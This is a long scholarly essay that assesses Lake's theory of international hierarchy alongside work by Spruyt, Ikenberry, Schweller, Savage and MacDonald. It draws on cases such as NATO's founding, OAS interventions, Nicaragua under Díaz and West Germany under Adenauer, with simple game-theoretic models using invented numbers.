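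Spruyt argues that the Russian offer gave Uzbekistan, which held the residual rights, another customer. That is probably right, but money wasn't the main issue. The Uzbek government wanted a partner that wouldn't ask about Andijan, and it might have expelled the Americans even if Russia had offered nothing.

The case is also awkward for Lake's later work, which treats the number of American troops per head of population as a sign of subordination. If hierarchy depends on who holds the residual rights, a host that can evict the troops is not very subordinate, at least with respect to the base. Lake would answer that troops affect more than the base. The US attacked Iraq from Saudi territory in 1991, which made Saudi Arabia a party to the war and a target for retaliation. The host does lose control over part of its security policy, but only until it chooses to end the arrangement.

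The states can also hand the residual rights to a third party, such as a supranational body. This protects the weaker state from its partner, but the third party then gains the leverage. Spruyt cites Simon Hix's work on the European Parliament, which used gaps in the European Union's rules to increase its power well beyond what many member states had intended.

### West Germany and the founding of NATO

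In his 1996 article, Lake asks why the United States and the Soviet Union, two great powers in similar positions after 1945, chose different arrangements in Europe. The US formed an alliance of independent states, while the Soviet Union ran an informal empire. The subordinate states in that empire still dealt with other countries in their own names, but Moscow had a large say in their domestic affairs.

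According to Wikisum, Lake explains the difference by both kinds of cost. Western Europe depended so heavily on American money and arms that Washington had little fear of abandonment. To rule the region, the United States would have had to run an occupation from across an ocean and turn on its own allies. The Soviet army was already throughout Eastern Europe, where it had fought without its Western allies, and Moscow extracted considerable resources from the region until 1956. Moscow also had more reason to fear opportunism, since most of its partners feared the Soviet Union more than they feared the West.

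On this reasoning, West Germany should have been under tighter control than the rest of Western Europe. The US, Britain and France were already occupying it, so they had made much of the effort that control required, and a rearmed Germany that turned on its neighbors would have been a disaster. The terms of 1949 fit this well. The Occupation Statute let the new West German government run most domestic affairs but reserved disarmament and foreign policy to the three powers. They also kept a residual right to take back full authority if they considered it essential to security.

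By 1955, the United States, Britain and France had exchanged most of their control over West Germany for more specific terms. West Germany recovered its sovereignty and joined NATO. It assigned its combat forces to the alliance's command and promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. Konrad Adenauer, the chancellor, had enough support at home for tying the country to the West. Spruyt's claim that incomplete contracts tend toward completeness describes this change fairly well. The three powers nevertheless kept their rights over Berlin and over Germany as a whole, two questions that nobody could yet settle.

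The US relied on Article 3 to keep the other members from shirking. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, told Britain and France in 1949 that the US wanted mutual aid, not another lend-lease, the wartime program that had supplied its allies with arms. But the article didn't specify how much each member had to contribute or what would happen if it fell short, so the US needed another way to influence how much they contributed.

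The *Mutual Defense Assistance Act of 1949* gave the United States a great deal of control over the military aid it sent its allies, but much less over the allies themselves. The act made up to $1 billion available to members of the North Atlantic Treaty, but held back $900 million until the president approved the alliance's recommendations for an integrated defense. After that, recipients could get aid only in accordance with the agreed plans. They couldn't pass American equipment on without the president's consent, and he had to end the aid if he decided that it no longer served the U.S. national interest. Each recipient could also end its own aid by asking.

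Lake's claim that recipients had to grant facilities and operating rights in return goes further. He cites Section 402 of the act, but the section doesn't mention either. It required the president to conclude an agreement with each recipient, or with a group of them, covering four matters:

- using the aid for the purposes of the act
- not transferring it without the president's consent
- keeping it secure
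- supplying equipment, services or other assistance to the US or to other eligible countries.

The last item could have covered base rights, and the president could add whatever else he thought necessary to protect American interests. So the law let him ask for bases but didn't make them a condition of aid.

Diplomatic records suggest that aid did not automatically bring operating rights and that Washington still had to negotiate for them. The State Department's *Policy Planning Staff Files* show that in 1949 the department wanted to approach France about bases in French North Africa "within the spirit" of the North Atlantic Treaty. The department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1951, Europe* lists talks on extending American base rights in the Azores, Portugal's islands in the mid-Atlantic, alongside the aid agreement that Portugal signed in January 1951.

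The alliance also created the post of Supreme Allied Commander, Europe, and gave it to Dwight Eisenhower in December 1950. Lake stresses that the commander reports to the American president. A single commander can settle military questions that no treaty could anticipate, such as where to send reserves during a battle. The governments still decided whether to fight at all, and they could take their forces back. France did so in 1966 while remaining a party to the treaty. (Working through an alliance also put some limits on the US, which made its leadership easier to accept.)

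In 1996, Lake described early NATO as relatively anarchic cooperation, but in 2009 he treated it as an example of American authority over a whole region. The two views are compatible if the alliance contained some hierarchy but much less than the Soviet bloc. But West Germany and France were in different positions. The West German government could not have canceled the occupying powers' rights in 1949, whereas the French government later left NATO's military command by announcing its withdrawal.

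### Can anyone measure these costs?

The main objection to the theory is that nobody can measure its two costs before states make their choice. Analysts can easily end up inferring the costs from the choice itself. If a great power chose control, they conclude that it must have expected high costs from opportunism or low costs from governing. Any choice would then confirm the theory.

Lake acknowledges much of this. According to Wikisum, his 1996 article identifies three difficulties. Both costs are hard to measure. They are also expectations, so they depend on what leaders thought might happen, including events that never happened. And we can observe only the relationship two states chose, not what the alternatives would have cost. Lake therefore presented the comparison of the two blocs as an illustration, not a scientific test.

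Lake adds in *The New Sovereignty in International Relations* that even the degree of hierarchy is hard to observe. States rarely write down who holds which rights. If authority works well, the dominant state may not need to give orders, because its subordinates anticipate what it wants or have come to want the same thing. Authority is often visible only when someone challenges it, and by then it has already begun to weaken.

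The Soviet case shows how hard the theory is to test. If the resources that Moscow took from Eastern Europe kept its governance costs low until 1956, one would expect it to loosen its control afterward. Instead, it crushed an uprising in Hungary that same year and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. A defender of the theory could reply that the danger of opportunism had also risen, as the uprising suggests. But the theory will fit almost any history if its defenders can assume higher governance costs or a greater danger of opportunism whenever they need to.

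A fairer test would use facts that predate the choice. Soviet troops shared the occupation of Austria with the Western powers, and Austria stayed out of the Soviet bloc, which fits Lake's point about sole occupation. Czechoslovakia fits less well. Soviet and American troops both left at the end of 1945, so by this measure the country should have been hard for Moscow to control, yet it was firmly in the Soviet bloc by 1948. The local Communist Party had won 38% of the vote in 1946 and took power largely by itself. If that made Czechoslovakia easy for Moscow to control, the explanation lies in its domestic politics, which the 1996 theory leaves out.

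## What keeps the dominant state to its side of the bargain?

The weaker partner usually has more to fear from opportunism than the dominant state does, although Lake's comparison of treaties with control starts from the danger that the weaker partner will behave opportunistically. Once the weaker partner has given up its other allies and admitted foreign troops, the dominant state could use those troops to dictate its trade policy or replace its government, since a force that can defend a country against its neighbors can probably do this too.

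The dominant state faces what economists call a commitment problem. It may sincerely want to promise restraint, and would gain if others believed the promise, but they can see that the state will be free to break its word later. Rulers have the same problem with their own subjects. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), a study of seventeenth-century England, North and Weingast argue that the same rule works very differently if the sovereign can easily revise it. The Stuart kings had a record of changing the terms of their loans, so lenders were wary. After the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament much more control over the Crown's finances, government debt grew more than tenfold within a decade. War with France gave the Crown a reason to borrow, but it also needed willing lenders.

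Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models leaders who need supporters to win power and are then tempted not to reward them. A leader who answers to no third party can credibly recruit only limited support, and does better by forming his supporters into a court that could depose him. Subordinate states have no such court, so the dominant state's restraint has to rest mostly on what it would lose by abusing them.

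### When restraint pays

A dominant state that abused its position would lose its subordinates' future compliance. Let r be its payoff in each period (a year, say) if it shows restraint, b its one-time gain from abuse, and n its payoff in each period after its subordinates withdraw. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one, from 0 for a state that ignores the future to almost 1 for a very patient one.

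If the dominant state always shows restraint, it gets r now, δr next period, δ²r the period after that, and so on, which adds up to r/(1 − δ). If it abuses its position, it gets b once and n from then on, or b + δn/(1 − δ) in total. Restraint is at least as good as abuse if

δ ≥ (b − r)/(b − n).

This is a standard result for repeated games, and it assumes that the subordinates never come back. Suppose that r = 4, b = 10 and n = 1. The threshold is then 6/9, or about 0.67. With a δ of 0.8, the dominant state gets 20 from restraint and 14 from abuse. With a δ of 0.5, it gets 8 from restraint and 11 from abuse, so nobody should trust it. Changing these invented numbers one at a time shows what matters:

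| Case | r | b | n | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 10 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Compliance is worth more | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Abuse pays more | 4 | 20 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Losing the subordinates hurts less | 4 | 10 | 3 | 0.86 |
| The dominant state is better off without them | 4 | 10 | 5 | None (the formula gives 1.2) |

The value of n is the dominant state's outside option. If the dominant state has bases elsewhere, or can do without any, it has less to lose from abusing its hosts, so it needs more patience to resist the temptation. If n is greater than r, no amount of patience is enough, because the subordinates are threatening to end an arrangement that the dominant state would prefer to end anyway.

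Patience is only part of δ, which also includes the chance that the relationship will continue. If a government gives next year a weight of 0.9 but sees a 30% chance that the common enemy will disappear, ending the exchange, its effective δ is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is slightly too low in the starting case.

The formula also takes for granted that the subordinates really would withdraw. Take the weak state from the earlier example, which valued the order at 10 and its lost autonomy at 4, and suppose that the dominant state now does things that cost it another 6 in every period. It is left with 0. It would leave if going it alone were worth 1, but not if a hostile neighbor had reduced that to −1. The countries that most need protection are therefore the least able to punish their protector. (This also bears on whether such a country consents to the arrangement in any meaningful sense.)

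### Agreeing on what counts as abuse

A small country that withdraws may do little harm. Losing one minor ally would hardly affect the United States, so n is low only if many subordinates withdraw together.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, analyzes the same difficulty among citizens. The ruler in his model needs the support of at least one of two groups. An abuse fails if both groups resist it, but if only one does, that group suffers the abuse as well as the losses from resisting. The ruler can therefore rob one group and share the proceeds with the other. Limits on the ruler hold only if respecting them is in the ruler's interest, which requires citizens to agree on what counts as a violation and to expect one another to act on it. Citizens differ in what they own and want, so they are unlikely to reach that agreement unaided. A constitution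 can help by publicly defining the limits.

Suppose that the victim of an abuse loses 3 and that each state that resists loses 1. The victim will resist if it expects the other state to join in, since it then avoids a loss of 3 by accepting a loss of 1. The other state would lose 1 to protect the victim, so it has a selfish reason to join only if it thinks that letting the abuse pass would raise its own chance of being the next victim by more than a third. Doubts about the response also make the dominant state harder to restrain. If there is only an even chance that subordinates will withdraw after an abuse, and they otherwise carry on as before, the lowest δ that restrains the dominant state in the starting case rises from 0.67 to 0.8.

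States in the Americas agreed in the 1948 charter of the Organization of American States that no state had the right to intervene in another's affairs, "directly or indirectly, for any reason whatever". Yet when American marines landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965, most of the other members voted to join the operation. Weingast's bystander has a reason to stay out of a fight, but these governments helped, perhaps because they disliked the intervention less than the prospect of another Cuba.

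### Can institutions bind the leader?

In *After Victory* (2000), the Princeton political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that international institutions can make a leading state's restraint believable. The winner of a major war can use its new power to dominate other states, or it can abandon them. If it wants an order that they will support, it has to convince them that it will do neither.

Ikenberry argues that the leading state keeps its side of the bargain through "strategic restraint". It joins institutions that limit what any member can do with a temporary advantage, much as a constitution limits what a party can do after winning an election. The losers can then accept the result without risking everything. Ikenberry finds increasingly ambitious attempts at this in the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. He expects it to work best among democracies, because their commitments are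 harder to reverse, and when the winner is much stronger than everyone else, because the others then have the most reason to fear the winner, which can also offer them the most in return.

The leading state gives up some immediate gains in return for rules that are easier to enforce and may continue to favor it after its power declines. Ikenberry, in *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), describes its restraint as a "currency" that it exchanges for the cooperation of others. Chad could offer to bind itself, but few states would offer anything in return because Chad can do them little harm. Other states value a superpower's restraint highly if they believe in it.

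How much freedom the leading state gives up depends on what it wants from other states. In Ikenberry's account, the United States had ambitious plans for Western Europe after 1945 and accepted a multilateral alliance to get the Europeans to cooperate. It wanted less from East Asia, chiefly bases, and was more dominant there, so it could sign a separate treaty with each country and keep more of its freedom.

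Institutions can also commit the leading state to consult weaker states before it acts, although it keeps the final decision. In terms of the formula, institutions could help in two ways. Consultation and written rules make an abuse easier to recognize, so subordinates are more likely to respond together. Putting the troops in a country under a joint command, with officers from several members, lowers b because the leading state can't as easily use them for its own purposes.

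A leading state has a strong incentive to bind others while leaving itself as free as possible. Ikenberry says so, and lists the vetoes, weighted votes and opt-outs that the United States obtained in the institutions it championed. At the International Monetary Fund, for instance, the United States can block the most important decisions on its own, because they need 85% of the votes and it has more than 15%.

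Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts that institutions can limit a dominant state. He argues that an institution the strongest state controls can bind weak members but not that state, and that an independent institution lacks the power to bind it. On his account, the United States therefore keeps to the rules when it wishes to. Its allies stayed with it after the Cold War because they saw its intentions as benign, and NATO's rules had little to do with their decision.

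The argument continued in Jervis, Nau and Schweller's *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002). Robert Jervis concedes that institutions can't restrain a major power once its leaders decide that their interests require breaking the rules. He argues that institutions matter earlier, by influencing what those leaders want and which options they have. Germany has no nuclear weapons, for example, partly because NATO had already met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. That case shows an institution influencing a subordinate, but Jervis admits that the leader, America, can resist much of this influence because of its power and insularity. Overall, he finds Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry.

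Henry Nau, the third contributor, gives more weight to the kind of states involved. He argues that if the allies trusted American intentions, it was because democracies share standards about the use of force. He adds that a realist like Schweller should expect a state without rivals to expand. Schweller replies that the United States did expand, by enlarging NATO and sending troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans, and that this doesn't look like restraint.

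Schweller also proposes a test of whether institutions slowly change what states want. If they do, members should break the rules less often over time, even while the leading state declines. The American record is at best mixed. Jentleson (2023) describes the United States as both abiding by the rules and abusing them. Following the UN Charter increased its power, as when it fought the Korean War under a UN command, but Cold War competition often gave it an interest in breaking the rules.

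In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorization. Ikenberry calls the Bush administration's conduct a puzzle for his own theory. The strong version of his claim was that the United States had bound itself too thoroughly to break free, yet the administration tried to. The weaker version was that a president could try but wouldn't want to, and would suffer consequences for it. Ikenberry thinks the administration may well have suffered them, and notes that it retreated in its last years.

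The allies split, much as in Weingast's problem. France and Germany opposed the war, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from Turkish territory, but Britain, Spain and Poland supported it. The United States went ahead with somewhat more difficulty. This fits Schweller's view of what institutions can prevent, although the added difficulty gives some support to Ikenberry's weaker claim. Ikenberry's reassessment, *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), adds the first Trump administration's attack on the postwar order to the cases his theory must explain, and the strain on American alliances has grown since.

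### How firm should the promise be?

A protector can also be too reliable. A subordinate with the unconditional guarantee that Lake warns against might start conflicts and leave its protector to fight them, a danger economists call moral hazard.

A vague promise of protection can restrain both a subordinate and its neighbor, as another example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the subordinate would gain 3 by provoking its neighbor if its protector backed it, and lose 6 if not. It will go ahead only if it thinks the probability of support is above two thirds. The neighbor would gain 4 by attacking the subordinate if the protector stayed out, and lose 8 if the protector fought. It will hold off if it thinks the probability of intervention is at least one third. If both believe the probability is about a half, the subordinate doesn't provoke its neighbor and the neighbor doesn't attack.

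This doesn't always work. If the neighbor would gain 20 from a successful attack, the probability that the protector will help must be at least 0.71 to deter it, and at that level the subordinate will provoke the neighbor. The protector then has to either make its help depend on who started the fight, which is often disputed, or directly control what the subordinate may do.

Ikenberry cites the political scientist Victor Cha, who argues that the United States formed separate alliances in East Asia partly to restrain anticommunist allies that might have dragged it into a larger war. Chiang Kai-shek, the ruler of Taiwan, wanted to retake mainland China. When the United States signed a defense treaty with him in 1954, the two governments also exchanged notes that made the use of force from Taiwan a matter for joint agreement. After that treaty ended in 1980, the United States generally declined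 for decades to say whether it would fight for Taiwan, hoping to discourage both an attack by Beijing and a declaration of independence by Taipei.

Vagueness makes the original commitment problem worse, though. A protector that never said exactly what it would do can abandon an ally without clearly breaking a promise, and its other subordinates will find it harder to agree that it did anything wrong.

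### Punishing defiance with other states' support

The dominant state may also punish a subordinate that defies it. Lake argues that the backing of other subordinates makes such punishment legitimate, citing the cases of the Dominican Republic, Grenada and Cuba. Punishment looks much like abuse to the target, so it matters how freely the other states gave their support.

In April 1965, supporters of Juan Bosch, an elected Dominican president whom the army had overthrown, rose up to restore him. President Lyndon Johnson feared a second Cuba and sent in the marines without first consulting the Organization of American States (OAS). Eight days later, the OAS approved the Inter-American Peace Force by 14 votes to 5 with one abstention, just reaching the required two-thirds majority. Chile, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay voted against. The 14 included the Dominican delegate, whose government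 had collapsed. The vote helped the United States justify its action, but it is weak evidence that the region recognized an American right to intervene.

Grenada is a better case for Lake. In October 1983, a faction of the island's Marxist government seized power and killed the prime minister, Maurice Bishop. Members of the Organization of Eastern Caribbean States asked the United States to intervene, and several of them sent soldiers or police, as did Jamaica and Barbados. Grenada's neighbors had their own reasons to be alarmed, so they probably weren't just doing what Washington wanted.

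But the UN General Assembly deplored the invasion by 108 votes to 9, and six of the nine were Caribbean countries that had taken part in it. The United States vetoed a similar resolution in the Security Council, where France and the Netherlands voted for it and Britain abstained. Lake would say the relevant community is the region, but he also includes states that "otherwise identify with one another", which surely covers NATO. If the analyst can choose which subordinates to count, almost any intervention will have some legitimacy.

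The support for punishing Cuba was broader, though less solid than Lake's summary suggests. He dates the unanimous vote for the quarantine during the missile crisis to 1964, but it took place in October 1962. The date matters because Soviet missiles had just appeared in Cuba, and other governments in the region had good reason to want them gone, whatever they thought of American authority.

Members were less united when the danger was less immediate. In January 1962, the members that had condemned Marxism-Leninism almost unanimously were split over excluding Cuba's government from the organization. Only 14 voted for exclusion, and Argentina, Brazil and Mexico were among the six that abstained. In 1964, Bolivia, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay voted against the mandatory sanctions, and Mexico never broke off relations with Havana.

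These divisions support Lake's argument in one respect. Bolivia depended heavily on American aid and voted no anyway, so refusing was evidently possible, and fear of the United States can't by itself explain all the votes in favor. But the divisions don't show that the governments voting yes felt obliged to, since many of them had their own reasons to fear Cuban-backed rebels.

The Organization of American States lifted its mandatory sanctions on Cuba in 1975, when the United States was temporarily relaxing its own. Lake notes that when the United States imposed tougher sanctions from 1981, the organization did not follow. From 1992, the UN General Assembly repeatedly called for an end to the American embargo, but Washington kept it in place. The embargo cost the United States little because Cuba was a small market.

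## Who in the subordinate state makes the bargain?

In Lake's 2009 account, a dominant state's authority comes from the citizens of the subordinate state, but diplomats cast the votes on Cuba and governments sign the agreements that bring in foreign troops. Ecuador's referendum on foreign bases was unusual because citizens voted on the question directly. A government might accept a base because the rent helps it stay in office, even though most of the population wants the troops gone. *The domestic consequences of hierarchy in international relations*, a thesis from the University of Texas, points out that research on hierarchy had treated states as single units, so scholars knew less about how hierarchy affects politics inside subordinate states.

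Lake began to revise the theory in *Legitimating Power* (2013), an article on how the United States makes its rule acceptable in legally sovereign countries. How it does so depends on how much a country gains from hierarchy and how close its median citizen is to the United States on policy. (The median citizen is the one in the middle when everyone is lined up from one extreme of opinion to the other.) Hierarchy is compatible with democracy if the gains are large or the preferences similar, as in Western Europe. If the gains are small and the preferences distant, as in Central America, hierarchy requires autocracy, and the governing elite keeps the benefits.

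Suppose, with made-up values, that policy runs from 0 to 1, and that the United States wants 1 but will settle for 0.6. The order it provides is worth 0.2 to the median citizen. If that citizen's ideal policy is 0.5, hierarchy would win a free vote, because the citizen loses 0.1 on policy and gains 0.2 from order. If the ideal is 0.1, the citizen loses 0.5 on policy, and hierarchy would lose the vote unless the order were worth more than 0.5. The United States could then reduce its demand to 0.3, which would leave the citizen indifferent, or support a government that doesn't have to win a free vote.

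### A bargain with an allied group

In *Indirect Rule* (2024), Lake treats the dominant state's partner as a friendly group within the subordinate state instead of its citizens as a whole. The version of the model below comes from Lake's 2020 slides.

Policy, x, again runs from 0 to 1. The opposition's ideal is 0, the dominant state's is 1, and the allied group's is a point a in between. The dominant state values a policy at σx, where σ stands for the specific assets it has at risk, such as a canal route. Without foreign help, the allied group obtains

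x = λπ,

where π is the group's effort to influence policy and λ is its leader's competence. If the dominant state provides support worth γ, the group obtains

x = λ(π + γ).

Some of this support helps the group suppress the opposition, and the rest is a side payment to the group. Lake calls the total the governance cost.

In an invented example, λ = 0.8, π = 0.5 and γ = 0.3. Policy is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 without support and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with it. The dominant state gains 0.24σ from giving support and spends 0.3, so support is worthwhile if σ is greater than 1.25. If σ is 2, the dominant state gets 0.80 without giving support and 1.28 − 0.30 = 0.98 with it.

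The allied group's gain depends on its ideal policy, a. If a is 0.7, support moves policy from 0.30 to 0.06 away from that ideal. If a is 0.5, support moves policy from 0.10 below the ideal to 0.14 above it, so the group will want a side payment of at least 0.04 to agree. The opposition loses 0.24 in both cases and receives nothing.

This exchange is quite different from the one Lake described in 2009, in which the dominant state supplies political order. Political order benefits nearly everyone in the country, including people who dislike the government. Here the dominant state supplies help against domestic opponents, who would be better off without the bargain.

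Oddly, the threshold of 1.25 is 1/λ, so the amount of support doesn't affect whether support is worthwhile. Yet Lake concludes that indirect rule is more likely when governance costs are smaller. His conclusion makes sense if influence costs more in some countries than in others. If the dominant state had to spend twice as much for the same effect, perhaps because the opposition was large and well organized, σ would have to exceed 2.5.

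### Threats and replacements

In the slides, the dominant state offers support and the allied group's leader offers a policy in return. If the dominant state rejects the leader's offer, it can accept whatever the group achieves alone, replace the leader, or fight. Lake calls the first option domestic rule, and it covers the ordinary relations between countries that scholars describe as anarchic.

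If the dominant state fights, it wins with probability p and gets its ideal policy. Fighting costs it c. On Lake's simplest formula, war is worth pσ − c, so a concession avoids force if

σx ≥ pσ − c.

With σ = 2, p = 0.7 and c = 0.5, war is worth 0.9 to the dominant state, so it would accept any policy of at least 0.45 without fighting. It would still rather support the allied group, because that yields 0.98.

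But this formula counts defeat as worth nothing, while Lake's own table of payoffs assumes that policy after a defeat is what the allied group could have achieved alone. Including that payoff adds 0.3 × 2 × 0.40 = 0.24 to the value of war, bringing it to 1.14. The smallest acceptable concession is then 0.57, and threatening war is better than indirect rule. But a government could easily misjudge the cost of a war by more than 0.2, and if fighting cost 0.7 instead of 0.5, war would be worth 0.94 and indirect rule would be better again.

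The dominant state benefits from replacing the leader if a more competent one is available at little expense. With the same support, a leader with λ = 0.9 would obtain 0.72 instead of 0.64. This is worth another 0.16 to the dominant state, so it should be willing to spend up to that amount on the replacement.

The slides apply the model to three regions. Lake marks the ratings for the Middle East as tentative.

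| | Caribbean basin, 1898–1932 | Europe, 1945–1955 | Middle East, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied group's ideal policy (a) | Moderate | High | Low |
| Allied group's power (π) | Moderate to high | High | Moderate to high |
| Leader's competence (λ) | Low to moderate | High | Moderate |
| Probability of US victory (p) | High | Moderate | High |
| Cost of war to the US (c) | Low | High | Moderate |
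| Governance costs (γ) | Low | Moderate | High |
| Cost of replacing the leader | Low | High | Moderate |

Lake predicts indirect rule in all three regions. He expects Washington to replace leaders often in the Caribbean and to use force there if they are sufficiently incompetent. In Europe, Washington might leave its allies to govern without help. These predictions about how the regions differ are sensible, but three cases of indirect rule can't show what causes it. For that we would also need countries where the United States had a lot at stake but indirect rule didn't develop, such as Iran after 1979.

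### Díaz and Adenauer

Lake opens the slides with two leaders, Adolfo Díaz of Nicaragua and Konrad Adenauer of West Germany. Díaz had worked for an American-owned mining company and helped finance a 1909 revolt against José Santos Zelaya, a Liberal president who had quarreled with Washington. Díaz, a Conservative, became president in 1911. New York banks lent his government money, and an American took charge of collecting the customs duties that secured the loans. When his former minister of war rebelled in 1912, Díaz asked Washington for help, and American marines and sailors put down the revolt. He won that year's election unopposed, with marines still in the country.

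In 1914 Díaz's government signed the Bryan–Chamorro Treaty. For $3 million, the United States got the exclusive right to build a canal across Nicaragua, along with leases on sites for naval bases. He had also proposed letting the United States intervene in Nicaragua to keep order, but the US Senate objected to including that right in the treaty.

Díaz returned to the presidency in 1926, during a civil war with the Liberals. The United States recognized him, sent the marines back, and arranged a settlement under which it would supervise the election of 1928. The Liberals won, but Washington kept its position in Nicaragua by working with the new president, José María Moncada, even though its old allies had lost. One Liberal commander, Augusto Sandino, rejected the settlement and fought the marines until they left in 1933.

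Adenauer's position was also weak at first. He became chancellor in 1949 by a single vote in parliament, after his Christian Democrats and their Bavarian partners won 31% of the popular vote. Kurt Schumacher, who led the opposition Social Democrats, called him the "chancellor of the Allies" and feared that tying the country to the West would prevent German reunification. The United States openly backed Adenauer. A few days before the 1953 election, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said Adenauer's defeat would be disastrous for Germany. Adenauer's parties won 45% that year and just over 50% in 1957. In 1960 the Social Democrats accepted West Germany's membership of NATO, and they kept the country in the alliance after one of them, Willy Brandt, became chancellor in 1969.

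Díaz and Adenauer both relied on American support, but Adenauer could win competitive elections. According to Lake, indirect rule is compatible with democracy when the group allied with the dominant state is large, and the relationship then "appears 'voluntary' or 'anarchic'" from outside. This is probably why many people would call Nicaragua under Díaz an American client but hesitate to call West Germany one.

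The model has no variable for the size of the group. The term π measures effort, and a few families with an army may influence policy as much as millions of voters. Lake rates the power of the Caribbean groups as moderate to high, although they were small. To draw a conclusion about democracy from the model, one has to bring back the median citizen of the 2013 article and ask whether the supported policy would win a free vote.

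West Germany met both of that article's conditions, so we can't use it to tell which matters more. Its voters had a lot to gain from protection because the Soviet army was in East Germany, and many also wanted roughly what Washington wanted.

### Supporting autocrats in the Middle East

*Legitimating Power* groups the Arab Middle East with Central America. The gains from hierarchy appear small there and local policy preferences are far from those of the United States, so the United States has backed sympathetic authoritarian rulers. For example, it gave Hosni Mubarak's government in Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid from the late 1980s until an uprising removed him in 2011.

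Mohamed Morsi, of the Islamist Muslim Brotherhood, won the presidential election the next year. On Lake's account we would expect an elected president from the opposition to loosen the tie with Washington. Morsi kept the peace treaty with Israel, and American aid continued. But the army, the main recipient of that aid, overthrew him after only a year, so he may never have been free to change much. The United States held back part of the aid after the coup and restored it in 2015.

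The Middle East is also the hardest of the three regions for the model to explain. Under the model, indirect rule is more likely when governance costs are low, but Lake rates them as high in the Middle East. He still predicts indirect rule there, presumably because the United States had so much at risk. In the 2013 article he doubts that the policy is worth it. He thinks a global counterinsurgency strategy might succeed over the long term, but that the United States would do better to retrench "East of Suez".

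In his review of *Indirect Rule*, Fordham, a political scientist at Binghamton University, lists several drawbacks of the practice. Keeping an ally in power may be expensive, and the ally may draw its patron into domestic or international conflicts. Supporting one faction also makes the other worse off and therefore hostile to the patron. He thinks this helps explain why anti-American feeling is common in countries that are officially allies, and why American efforts to promote democracy have been half-hearted. In the model, a free election could give control of policy to the group that wants 0.

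Fordham finds the mechanism persuasive but says the book's case studies suggest that other processes are at work too. He also notes that resistance to American power took very different forms, from Schumacher's speeches in parliament to Sandino's guerrilla war. The model represents both the same way, as a group whose preferred policy is 0.

Zürn credits Lake with showing that the institutions founded after 1945 expressed inequality and dominance rather than a contract among equals, but he complains that Lake neglects the history behind people's preferences. That complaint applies well to both leaders. The model takes the allied group's ideal policy as given, but Díaz had made his career in an American company. In the first years after the war, the occupying powers decided which parties and newspapers could operate in West Germany. If a dominant state helps create the group that later agrees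 with it, the agreement is weaker evidence that the country wanted the bargain.

### Why rulers trade away control

Díaz's offer to let the United States intervene makes sense if rulers give up sovereignty to stay in power, as Savage argues in *Political Survival and Sovereignty in International Relations*. He finds that they are most willing to do so where they gain the most from rent-seeking, which means using political control to extract wealth. If losing office means losing everything, even a ruler who values power highly is much better off sharing control with a foreign state than being out of office.

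Georgia is his opening example. A coalition of warlords had recently put Eduard Shevardnadze in power, and he faced a revolt by supporters of the president they had overthrown. Russia offered to help. In return, Shevardnadze let Russian forces stay in Georgia, accepted more Russian influence over his government, and joined the Commonwealth of Independent States, a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics. The rebels lost, and Shevardnadze stayed in office.

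Russia was also supporting separatists in two Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Savage argues that a dominant state can build control by dealing with groups below the national government while also bargaining with that government. Georgia as a whole lost a great deal. It no longer governed large parts of its territory, and Russia, which had rescued its leader, was helping to keep those areas outside its control.

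Savage draws most of his evidence from Russia and the other former Soviet states. He adds historical cases from China, Egypt and the Ottoman Empire, and a statistical analysis of countries around the world since 1945. The Ottoman case shows how much rulers may concede without losing their thrones. At one point, a debt administration that was effectively a European agency inside the Ottoman state controlled about 27% of the state's revenue.

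Lake's 2009 theory and Savage's should predict different concessions from a country that has no foreign enemies but whose ruler is in danger of being overthrown. In Lake's theory the bargain is made on behalf of the citizens, who gain little from protection, so the country would concede little. In Savage's the ruler makes the bargain and might concede almost anything to stay in power. Nicaragua in 1911 was close to this case, and it seems to fit Savage's account much better.

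### Brokers and borrowed authority

A local ally also has people who already obey it, which a dominant state usually lacks. MacDonald (2017) argues in *Embedded authority* that authority between states works very differently from authority within them, because it depends less on written law than on informal practices and subtle manipulation. Ties between people and groups create positions from which a dominant state can appropriate the authority of local intermediaries and organize how they share it.

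MacDonald uses three ideas from the study of networks. Access concerns a dominant state's ties to the local society. Brokerage is the advantage of standing between groups that have no direct connection. Yoking joins groups that used to be separate.

British rule in India, which MacDonald draws on, shows how brokerage can work. The East India Company placed agents called residents at the courts of Indian princes. Under a treaty of 1800, the ruler of Hyderabad could not negotiate with any other power without first consulting the Company. Through similar treaties with other princes, the Company could keep them from uniting against it. People in Hyderabad went on obeying their own ruler, and they didn't need to believe that a British trading company had any right to command them.

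On this view, the dominant state relies on the authority a local prince already has. The people obey the prince out of custom or religion, and the prince obeys the dominant state's resident out of fear or interest. Both relationships may last for generations without a bargain between the dominant state and the people.

Networks may also explain some of the costs that Lake's model takes as given. In the earlier example with σ = 2, support gained the dominant state 0.48 for an outlay of 0.30, a surplus of 0.18. If only one local group can deliver the policy, it can demand most of that surplus, but if three rival groups could deliver it equally well, competition among them would leave nearly all of it to the dominant state. A scholar would have to map these ties before looking at the outcome, though, to avoid attributing any dominant state's success to a good network after the fact.

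Factions in the dominant state matter too. In *International Legitimacy Lost?* (2018), an address to the American Political Science Association, Lake argues that the postwar order relied on an internationalist coalition within the United States, which a populist and nationalist coalition now challenges. He treats Donald Trump as a sign of this change rather than its cause. The model fixes the dominant state's ideal policy at 1, but an allied group that has risked its domestic reputation on one American policy may find that the next administration wants another.

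### Can a faction bind a people?

A bargain made by treaty can legally outlast the government that made it, because a treaty binds the state and later governments inherit it. The Bryan–Chamorro Treaty between the United States and Nicaragua outlasted Díaz's final term by about four decades, until the two countries ended it in 1971.

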